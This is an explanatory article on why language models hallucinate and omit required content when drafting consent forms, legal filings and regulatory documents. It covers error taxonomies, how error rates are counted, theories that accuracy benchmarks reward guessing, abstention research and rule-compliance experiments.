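# Hallucination and Unreliability of Language Models in Text That Must Meet Legal or Ethical Requirements

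## What does it mean for generated text to be wrong or non-compliant?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write. Lawyers, hospitals, research teams and personnel departments use these models to draft court filings, clinical notes, consent forms, privacy assessments and interview questions. Such documents must be true and must follow rules about what they include and leave out. A hallucination is a plausible statement from a model that is false or that its source does not support. Text is non-compliant if it breaks a rule or omits something a rule requires, even if it contains no false sentence. Both failures occur in practice. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified over 1,000 court filings that contained hallucinated citations.

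### How a language model writes

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

Suppose a draft has reached the words "Your participation will last twelve" and the correct next word is "months". The model might give "months" a probability of 0.85 and "weeks" 0.12. Most runs will then produce "months", but roughly one in eight will produce "weeks" in an equally fluent sentence. Engineers can make the software always choose the most probable token, which makes the output more repeatable, but if that token is "weeks", the sentence will be wrong every time. Pasting the right document into the prompt makes the right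 word more probable, often much more, but no step in generation compares the finished sentence with the document. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count this probabilistic selection among the factors that shape a model's errors while it is running, as distinct from those introduced by training.

The probabilities are computed from the model's parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. "Large" and "small" refer to the number of parameters, but there is no agreed cutoff. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published upper limits for a small model of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, along with definitions based only on whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic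 AI* (2025) uses the hardware definition and would count most models below 10 billion parameters as small.

Memory explains why the two definitions roughly agree. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) estimates that a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes for the parameters alone at the common precision of two bytes each, and half that at one byte each. A good desktop graphics card can hold such a model. The largest models need data centres, where companies train them and serve them to many users at once, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A hospital or a law firm can therefore run a small model on its own premises, so that patient records and client papers never leave.

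### Truth, faithfulness and rules

Before joining a clinical trial, a volunteer reads and signs a consent form, which must state the trial's purpose, procedures, duration and risks. In an invented example, a twelve-month trial tests a new tablet for high blood pressure, with eight clinic visits and a blood sample at each. The known risks are dizziness and, rarely, kidney damage. All of this is in the protocol, the trial's master plan, which is included in the model's prompt. *InformGen* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a drafting system built around those four sections. In its collection of 900 trials, mostly of cancer treatments, most protocols ran to 50 to 100 pages and most forms to 10 to 20, so whoever drafts a form has to leave out much of the protocol.

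Such a draft can fail against three standards: truth about the world, faithfulness to the source, and satisfaction of a rule.

Generated text can be true without being faithful to its source, or faithful without being true. If the draft adds that high blood pressure is a major cause of stroke, the addition is true, but the protocol may not mention it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that may be accurate but is absent from the reference text. If the trial team has since raised the number of visits to ten and somebody gave the model the old protocol, "eight visits" is faithful to that protocol but misinforms the volunteer.

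Some researchers would not call that last error a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats correctness about the world separately, as factuality. Under this definition, a model with training data ending in September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date but not hallucinating. A model that answers "Paris" when its input document gives Mars as the location of the 2024 Games is hallucinating, although Paris is correct. The researchers argue that an evaluator can define consistency with respect to the model, whereas truth needs an outside arbiter and can be controversial. The remedies also differ, since declining to answer avoids hallucination but does not give the model the missing knowledge. The distinction is sensible for people who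 build models, but the broader definition (false, or unsupported by the source) fits regulated documents better, because an outdated fact does the same harm to a trial volunteer or a judge as an invented one.

Researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic errors differently. Alansari and Luqman call an error intrinsic when it contradicts the source and extrinsic when it adds something the source does not contain. Bang and colleagues call an error intrinsic when the input does not support it, and define extrinsic errors in relation to the training data. The 1797 detail is therefore extrinsic in the first scheme and intrinsic in the second. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces several such redefinitions, and tests built on different definitions measure different things. It is clearer to classify a claim as supported by the source, contradicted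 by it, or unsupported, meaning that the source does not address it.

In law, faithfulness means that the cited authority supports the proposition. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, gives the example of a statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement was correct at the time of the study, and *Miranda* is a real case, but it concerns police interrogation. The study calls such an answer "misgrounded" and counts it as hallucinated, just as it does a false one. Vendors have used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. The study points out that, by that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question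 would be free of hallucinations.

Court records supply plenty of real examples, and Liu and colleagues sorted them into five types:

- a citation that matches no case;
- a case name attached to a different case's reference;
- the right case with the wrong page;
- a quotation whose words do not appear in the opinion;
- a real case that does not support the point.

They give an example of misrepresented content from *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a Pennsylvania federal case, in which a brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the need to show the precise content and origin of defamatory statements. *Blackwell* is a real case, but the opinion says nothing about this requirement. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) also includes mistakes about a source's legal authority, such as relying on a local regulation to override a superior statute. Models can misrepresent legal materials even when they are given the correct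 text. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) treats this as a separate type of error because a slightly misstated holding can change the whole analysis.

The third standard is compliance with rules. Text typically fails it by omission, meaning that it leaves out something a rule or a source requires it to contain. If the blood-pressure form left out the sentence about kidney damage, every remaining sentence would still be true and faithful to the protocol, but the form would be defective because US rules require a description of any reasonably foreseeable risks.

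Human authors also leave out required information. The SUPPORT trial compared lower and higher oxygen levels in very premature infants. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, regulators found in March 2013 that the study had violated consent rules by failing to describe foreseeable risks, including blindness and neurological damage. In a letter that June, the regulator, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2013), explained that the University of Alabama at Birmingham's form did not mention any risk associated with lower oxygen levels. The complaint was about missing content, so a fact-checker who checked each sentence for falsehoods could have passed the form.

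Text can also comply with a rule and still be false. The false statement "You will take part for six months" would pass a checklist that only requires the blood-pressure form to include a duration. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the duration sections almost always satisfied the rules, but factual errors persisted in them.

It seems a mistake to call every wrong or non-compliant output a hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists ethical violations as a category of hallucination and includes legal inaccuracies in that category. A misstatement of the law is a hallucination, since it is false. But a missing risk or an improper interview question is not a false statement, so fact-checking will not find it.

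### Legal and ethical requirements

Legal requirements can prescribe a document's content, forbid certain content, or require accuracy. *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, the section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) that covers trials of drugs and medical devices, lists eight basic elements of consent, including the trial's purpose, expected duration, procedures and foreseeable risks. For many trials, it also prescribes the exact wording of a short statement about the public trial registry. Consent forms may not include language that makes volunteers waive, or appear to waive, their legal rights. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. Citations in court filings must be accurate, and judges have called the use of fabricated cases an abuse of the adversary system.

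Ethical requirements cover informed consent in the fuller sense that the person understands and chooses freely, as well as professional codes, confidentiality, and fairness to the people a document affects. They often ask for more than the law does. Good clinical practice, the research profession's standard for running trials, calls for consent forms to give the probability of random assignment to each treatment. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Informed Consent Guidance* points out that US regulations do not require every consent element listed in good clinical practice. Official advice falls somewhere between law and ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 draft guidance, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*, explains that "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. Someone who scores generated text against such a document has to know which of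 its sentences are binding.

Courts sometimes move the boundary by turning an ethical duty into a legal one, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which carried a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would obstruct a vaginal delivery. Her doctor did not warn her, and her son was born with serious disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose risks to which a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance. The case concerned treatment, not research, but its reasoning matters for automating disclosure because a programmer cannot write the rule as "list every risk above 1%". Whether a risk is significant depends on the facts and does not reduce to percentages, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*.

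How to check a requirement therefore depends little on whether it is legal or ethical. Software can check for exact wording and exact matches, but words such as "reasonable", "understandable" and "appropriate" call for judgment. A single requirement often includes both kinds of criteria.

| Requirement | What software can check mechanically | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Registry statement | Whether the exact wording is present | Whether the trial is of a type that needs it |
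| Duration | Whether the figure matches the protocol | What counts as taking part, if the protocol is vague |
| Risks | Whether each risk on an agreed list appears | Which risks are reasonably foreseeable |
| No waiver of rights | Whether known waiver phrases occur | Whether other wording appears to waive a right |
| Understandable language | Length of words and sentences | Whether these volunteers would understand it |
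| Legal citation | Whether the case exists and the quotation matches | Whether the case supports the point |
| Confidentiality | Whether names or record numbers occur | Whether the remaining details identify someone |
| Fair hiring questions | Whether a listed forbidden question occurs | Whether a harmless-looking question does the same work |

Even mechanical checks require access to the right records. Liu and colleagues attribute some failures of automated citation checking to the difficulty of getting case texts and page numbers without a commercial subscription.

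### Counting errors

Three easily confused measures recur in the research. The claim-level rate is the share of individual claims that are hallucinated. "You will make eight visits over twelve months and give blood at each" contains three claims, any of which can be wrong while the others are right. The answer-level rate is the share of whole answers or documents that contain at least one hallucinated claim. The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that a document satisfies. Liu and colleagues report hallucinations per citation, and *Hallucination-Free?* reports them per answer, so their figures can't be compared without conversion.

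The conversion is simple if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Let p be the claim-level rate and n the number of claims. Each claim is sound with probability 1 − p, all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a consent form with 40 claims has a 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, chance of containing at least one error. With 200 claims, the chance rises to about 87%. Reducing it to 5% for the 40-claim form would require an error rate of about 0.13%, or one claim in 780.

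Real errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads the visit schedule may get every claim about visits wrong, and this clustering puts more errors into fewer documents. With 40 claims per form and a 1% error rate per claim, the share of forms containing an error could range from 1%, if every claim in the affected forms were wrong, to 40%, if no form had more than one error. The 33% figure, which assumes independence, is towards the upper end of that range. If a study reports only a claim-level rate, readers can't tell where in the range its documents fall.

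Neither hallucination rate captures omissions, because both count only claims that appear in the text. Wang and colleagues capture omissions by starting from a list of up to five key facts per section, taken from a human-written form, and checking whether the generated text conveys each one correctly. Their "factual accuracy" therefore falls when facts are missing as well as when they are wrong, so an accuracy of 90% does not mean that one claim in ten is false.

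Compliance rates can also mislead, because meeting most of the legal requirements is not enough. Wang and colleagues score forms against 18 core rules. A form that meets 17 of them has a compliance rate of 94%, but an ethics board should reject it if the missing item is the description of risks. Failures compound across rules as they do across claims. If a system met each of the 18 rules 99% of the time, independently, about one form in six would break at least one.

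## Why do language models state false things confidently?

Token sampling explains how a model can produce a false sentence, but not why it so often gives a specific wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots asked for context or expressed uncertainty.

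The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which gives an influential two-part explanation. Training on text makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, explains the same argument more fully.

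### Errors from error-free training text

Developers train a model in two main stages. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to predict a vast collection of text, and post-training turns the result into an assistant, partly through feedback on its answers. The first half of the theory concerns pretraining and assumes, in the model's favor, that every statement in the training text is true. Pretraining teaches the model to match the probabilities of language in general, so the model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and some of those are false. A model could avoid errors by only repeating the training text or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but pretraining isn't designed to produce either behavior.

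To estimate how many errors follow, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with sorting. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, a sorter receives plausible statements, half of them drawn from the true training text and half picked at random from all the possible errors, and has to label each one valid or erroneous. Any language model can do this job. The sorter looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement and labels it valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the model's mistakes in sorting to its mistakes in writing:

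err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of statements that the model mislabels in the sorting problem.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones.
- **δ** concerns the statements that the model rates above the threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that falls among them and the share of the training text that does.

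The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the sorting problem. Half of that problem consists of errors in equal shares, so each error accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the total. The model mislabels an error as valid only if it gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the sorting problem. It mislabels a true statement when the statement's probability falls below the threshold. The share of the model's output below the threshold must be within δ of the share of true text there. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, and the rest consists of errors.

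A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the true date, which carries half the weight in the classification problem, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

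If the model instead replied "I don't know" every time, while the training text always gave a date, it would make no errors. The theorem would still hold, because δ would rise to 1 and the bound would fall below zero. δ is a weak measure of calibration, in the sense that a calibrated weather forecaster is right about how often it rains. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since otherwise the model could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down. The bound therefore limits how low a freshly pretrained model's error rate can be. A finished assistant can go below that limit, but only by becoming badly calibrated in this sense, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be badly calibrated.

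### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the "singleton rate", the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is the singleton rate minus three terms: δ, which measures the model's miscalibration, one that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and one that shrinks as the training text grows. They also describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

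The reason for counting facts seen once comes from an estimator by Alan Turing. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many facts of the same kind are probably missing from it. A model asked for a missing birthday has learned what a birthday looks like but not which date is right. Models seldom get a country's capital wrong because every capital appears many times.

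Law probably has a high singleton rate. Thousands of opinions, textbooks and articles discuss *Miranda* and *Brown*, but hardly anybody writes about an ordinary trial-court ruling, and a local court's limit on the length of briefs may appear on a single web page. An amendment starts with few mentions, while the wording it replaced may have hundreds. This is an inference, since Kalai and colleagues do not measure legal text. The theory also fits some legal facts better than others. Its theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the rest, which is nearly true of docket numbers, page numbers and filing dates. A holding is less arbitrary, and a model can sometimes predict it from the surrounding doctrine. The theory therefore predicts more errors on obscure law than on famous law, but the error rate has to be measured by testing models on legal questions.

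Models have been notorious for inventing references, even though the singleton rate for references should be low because people cite published works repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum, and that models may also invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can be unsuited to reproducing a fact however often the fact appears. Their extreme example is a program of the 1980s type that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" both times, so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" and must err at least half the time. Modern models handle that sentence easily, but the example suggests why they can give the wrong page number even for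 a much-cited court case.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training reduces hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues list several techniques that work. They argue that the rest persists because developers choose between models largely by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than declining to answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks (standard tests) they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. But its ten-point scale gives a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply containing hallucinations.

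Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much accuracy scores can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63.2%. GPT-5-mini would be the better choice for nearly any legal or medical purpose.

The obvious remedy is to penalise errors. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when

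p > L/(1 + L).

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, L = 0, so this threshold, t, is zero and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

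A 90% confidence threshold is too low for most regulated documents. If a model wrote a consent form with 40 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being correct, the form would have about a 1.5% chance of being free of errors.

To test the incentives, the researchers applied a simple fix to four leading models of the time. Each model answers a question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands. If not, the model answers "I don't know". The researchers ran the queries in February 2026 with default settings and did not try to make the comparison between models fair. The table gives results on SimpleQA when the question did not mention scoring. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score at a penalty of 1.

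| Model | Correct, no fix | Wrong, no fix | Correct, with fix | Wrong, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The fix cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds, but it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it scored higher at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining has no benefit, the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by a point or two.

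More worryingly, when the models without the fix were told that they would lose 3 or 9 points for an error, they generally abstained more often, but not nearly enough. All four had negative scores at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage one particular fix. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from such scores, because the study didn't train models under different incentives and compare the results. Kalai and colleagues also concede that open rubrics have a practical problem, since real users rarely tell a model how confident it must be. For example, a paralegal who asks for a supporting case doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong one.

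### Answering or abstaining inside the model

A model may guess when it should abstain because nothing inside it distinguishes questions it should answer from those it shouldn't, or because something does but has too little effect on the output. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for the second explanation. It studies ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, using questions that have no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. The last two kinds closely resemble drafting a form from a protocol with a page missing.

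The researchers looked at the scores that a model gives to its possible first tokens. They defined a margin as the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer minus the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. So the models' scores contained information about which questions they could answer. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

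A language model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a block that processes the result. To find which of these parts were responsible, the researchers gave every head and block an adjustable gate that controlled how much it contributed, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then trained the gates further, once with added pressure to open and once with added pressure to close. They classed a part as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed shut despite the pressure to open. The great majority of parts followed the pressure and were classed as irrelevant. The rest formed the circuit, which contained 5.2% of the parts in the median model.

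The parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a tendency to answer builds up first, and that the later parts are often too weak to reverse it. Their interventions mostly support this conclusion. When they amplified the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold, wrongful answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, though wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying these parts a thousandfold left many wrongful answers, whereas strongly amplifying the answer-promoting parts nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

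Unexpectedly, removing the answer-promoting parts made the models answer more often. The researchers think these parts also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so the circuit does more than balance two opposing signals. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a misremembered page number for a real case, and the largest model in its follow-up tests had 35 billion parameters. It is still good evidence that models sometimes hallucinate because they don't use information they have. A small classifier using the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the model's own margin, which suggests that engineers can improve abstention.

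### False premises and outdated facts

A false-premise question rests on a mistaken assumption that a correct answer must reject. For example, if a coordinator on the blood-pressure trial asks a model to summarise the protocol's section on kidney biopsies, and the trial has no biopsies, the model should say so. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which even leading models did not reliably abstain when a question had a false premise, lacked necessary context or concerned an unknowable future event. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem.

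Both halves of the Kalai theory suggest reasons why models accept false assumptions in questions. In ordinary text, an answer usually accepts the assumptions of the question before it, so the most likely continuation does too. And most tests contain only answerable questions, so a model earns no marks for rejecting a question. The Bias Benchmark for QA is one exception. It describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But Kalai and colleagues point out that such tests seldom feature in the headline rankings. In regulated documents, templates can cause the same problem. A heading such as "Risks of the biopsy" carries the same false assumption as the coordinator's question, and a model filling in the form is statistically likely to write a paragraph under it.

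Outdated training data can also produce confident errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the causes of hallucination, together with gaps, noise and conflicting information. If a rule changed after the training text was collected, the new version is absent from that text. If it changed shortly before, the new version may appear once and the old one hundreds of times, so the model will assign the old version a higher probability and state it confidently. The two-answer fix in the SimpleQA experiment would probably miss this kind of error, because both answers would agree on the old rule.

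### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin and colleagues argue that hallucination is unavoidable, and offer a proof. They list all possible models and all possible questions in order, then define a "truth" under which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about something, regardless of its size or training. They add that no computer program can solve some problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop running.

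OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, argues the opposite, that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, and it counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination. If "I don't know" is not a hallucination, the conclusion doesn't follow. The proof also doesn't indicate how often a model will be wrong about real questions, because it defines the correct answers specifically so that each model will get some wrong. It is of almost no practical use to somebody deciding whether to let a model draft a privacy notice.

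The Kalai bound may matter less for current models, which can search the web and reason at length before they answer. The 2025 version says that its analysis covers such systems because it does not depend on next-word prediction or on any particular design. That seems formally correct, since the theorem applies to any system that assigns probabilities to answers. But the result about rare facts assumes that the answer is random given the question. Once a search has put the text of the local rule into the prompt, the model can copy the answer, so the sorting problem becomes easy and the bound becomes very small. Post-training can also weaken the bound by making δ large, as the "I don't know" example showed. The bound therefore explains where the tendency to state false things comes from, but it does not set a minimum error rate for a finished product with good sources.

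The argument about incentives holds up better. OpenAI points out in its summary that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or ability to search and reason, because some questions have no available answer. If a search finds no case on point, the model must still either say so or produce something plausible.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis regularly tests this choice with questions on law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. On the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

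That rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one anyway. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the earlier version of the test. Out of 100 questions, the model got about 67 right and 24 wrong, and it left the other 9 unanswered or partly answered. The hallucination rate is therefore about 24 out of 33, not 24 out of 100.

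A model can therefore have a low rate while knowing very little. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded its lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost always declined to answer when it didn't answer correctly. For this reason, Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of L = 1.

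Models have improved a great deal on this test. When it came out in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version from which the tester has removed questions that had become too easy. Accuracy and net scores together imply that Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5 and 39% for Grok 4 a year earlier.

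Most of that gain seems to come from knowing more, at least in Anthropic's models. Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5 (72.6% against 63.6%) because it attempted more of the questions it could not answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose 14 percentage points to 50%. The figures for Fable 5.2 imply a rate of roughly 57%. Google's rate of 4% shows that a leading model can behave quite differently.

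The difference matters more as the penalty for errors rises. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 would score about 43, well above constant abstention, which none of the four models in the SimpleQA experiment outscored. With a penalty of 9, it would score about −29, below constant abstention. Gemini 4 Carbon gets at most 4% of all questions wrong, whatever its accuracy, and with the same penalty it would outscore constant abstention if it answered more than about 27% correctly. These comparisons are rough because the tester did not tell the models about a penalty, and they might have abstained more if it had.

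## Why do models break rules they have been given?

Better knowledge and more abstention keep false statements out of a document, but they don't supply a missing paragraph or remove an unlawful question. Many people still expect models to be good at compliance because a technical standard is essentially a set of instructions, and developers train models to follow instructions (Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi, *Standardizing Intelligence*, 2025).

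Models often break rules they have been given, and there are four plausible explanations. The rule may be too vague to determine what the document needs, the model may omit items from a long list of requirements, the user may ask for something the rule forbids, or the model may imitate defective documents that are common in its training text. Experiments strongly support conflict with the user's request as an explanation and give some support to vagueness. The evidence on long lists is mixed, and the evidence for imitation is indirect.

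### Vague rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before they handle personal data in high-risk ways. Under Article 35(7), the assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, analyse whether the processing is appropriate to that purpose, analyse the risks to the people concerned, and list the measures that will reduce those risks. The article doesn't prescribe a format.

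The digital battery passport introduced by the EU Battery Regulation is far more exact. A QR code or similar tag on the battery links to a record of its identity, materials, carbon footprint, performance, and repair and recycling instructions. An industry association publishes a template that names each field in the record's materials section, such as the concentration of each hazardous substance.

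Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had five models write both documents, using only the materials part of the passport. They used four prompts with different amounts of guidance and ran each prompt 20 times per model, for 800 outputs in total. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the five is a leading model today.

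To measure consistency, the researchers checked whether the same fields appeared every time a model repeated the same task. A score of 1 means that every field appeared in all 20 runs. On the battery passport, the models scored 1.00 with nearly every prompt, and the lowest score was 0.77, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one of the middle prompts. The scores for the impact assessment were much lower:

| Model | Model decides the sections | Text of Article 35(7) | Plain-language summary | List of 21 required items |
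|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

When the prompt quoted the exact words of Article 35(7), the models were about as inconsistent as when they chose the sections themselves. They improved clearly only when the researchers turned the four legal requirements into 21 specific items, such as the lawful basis for the processing and how long the organisation will keep the data.

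A consistent document can still be incomplete. Qwen2.5 wrote the most consistent impact assessments, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral included the largest number of required fields. All the models reliably covered the risks, the technical safeguards, and the categories of data and people. But on average they described compliance mechanisms less than half the time. Some also left out the risk that remains after the safeguards, the limits on storage, or the organisations that control and process the data.

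These omissions follow the wording of Article 35(7), which explicitly requires an assessment to cover risks and safeguards, while storage limits come from other parts of the GDPR. A model could therefore address all four of the article's points and still omit something the regulation requires elsewhere. Bücheler and colleagues suggest adding those other requirements to the prompt. For most models, the 21-item list did produce the most complete assessments, but the researchers wrote both the list and the scoring key, so part of the gain may come from overlap between the two.

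### Long lists of requirements

For most of the models, the 21-item prompt produced fewer omissions than the shorter ones, the opposite of what would be expected if models tend to omit items from long lists. Twenty-one items may be too few to cause omissions. The study didn't vary list length while keeping everything else the same, so it can't show at what length omissions begin.

The battery passports give some evidence that long prompts do harm, though to the form of the document and not to its content. Seven of the ten required fields appeared in every passport from nearly every model, and Ministral, the one exception, still included the other three 98% of the time. But a passport also has to be a file that other companies' software can read. The researchers checked this in three stages:

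- **Readable file.** Of the 400 passports, 329 (82.2%) were valid JSON, a common format for structured data.
- **Correct schema.** 253 (63.2%) also matched the schema, the formal description of which fields may appear and what type of value each one takes.
- **Full technical validity.** Only 13 (3.2%) passed every check, including whether names were unique and whether the parts of the file agreed with one another.

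Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the full check, at 11.2%, and three of the five models never passed it. A reader who checked only the content would have judged nearly all of these files complete.

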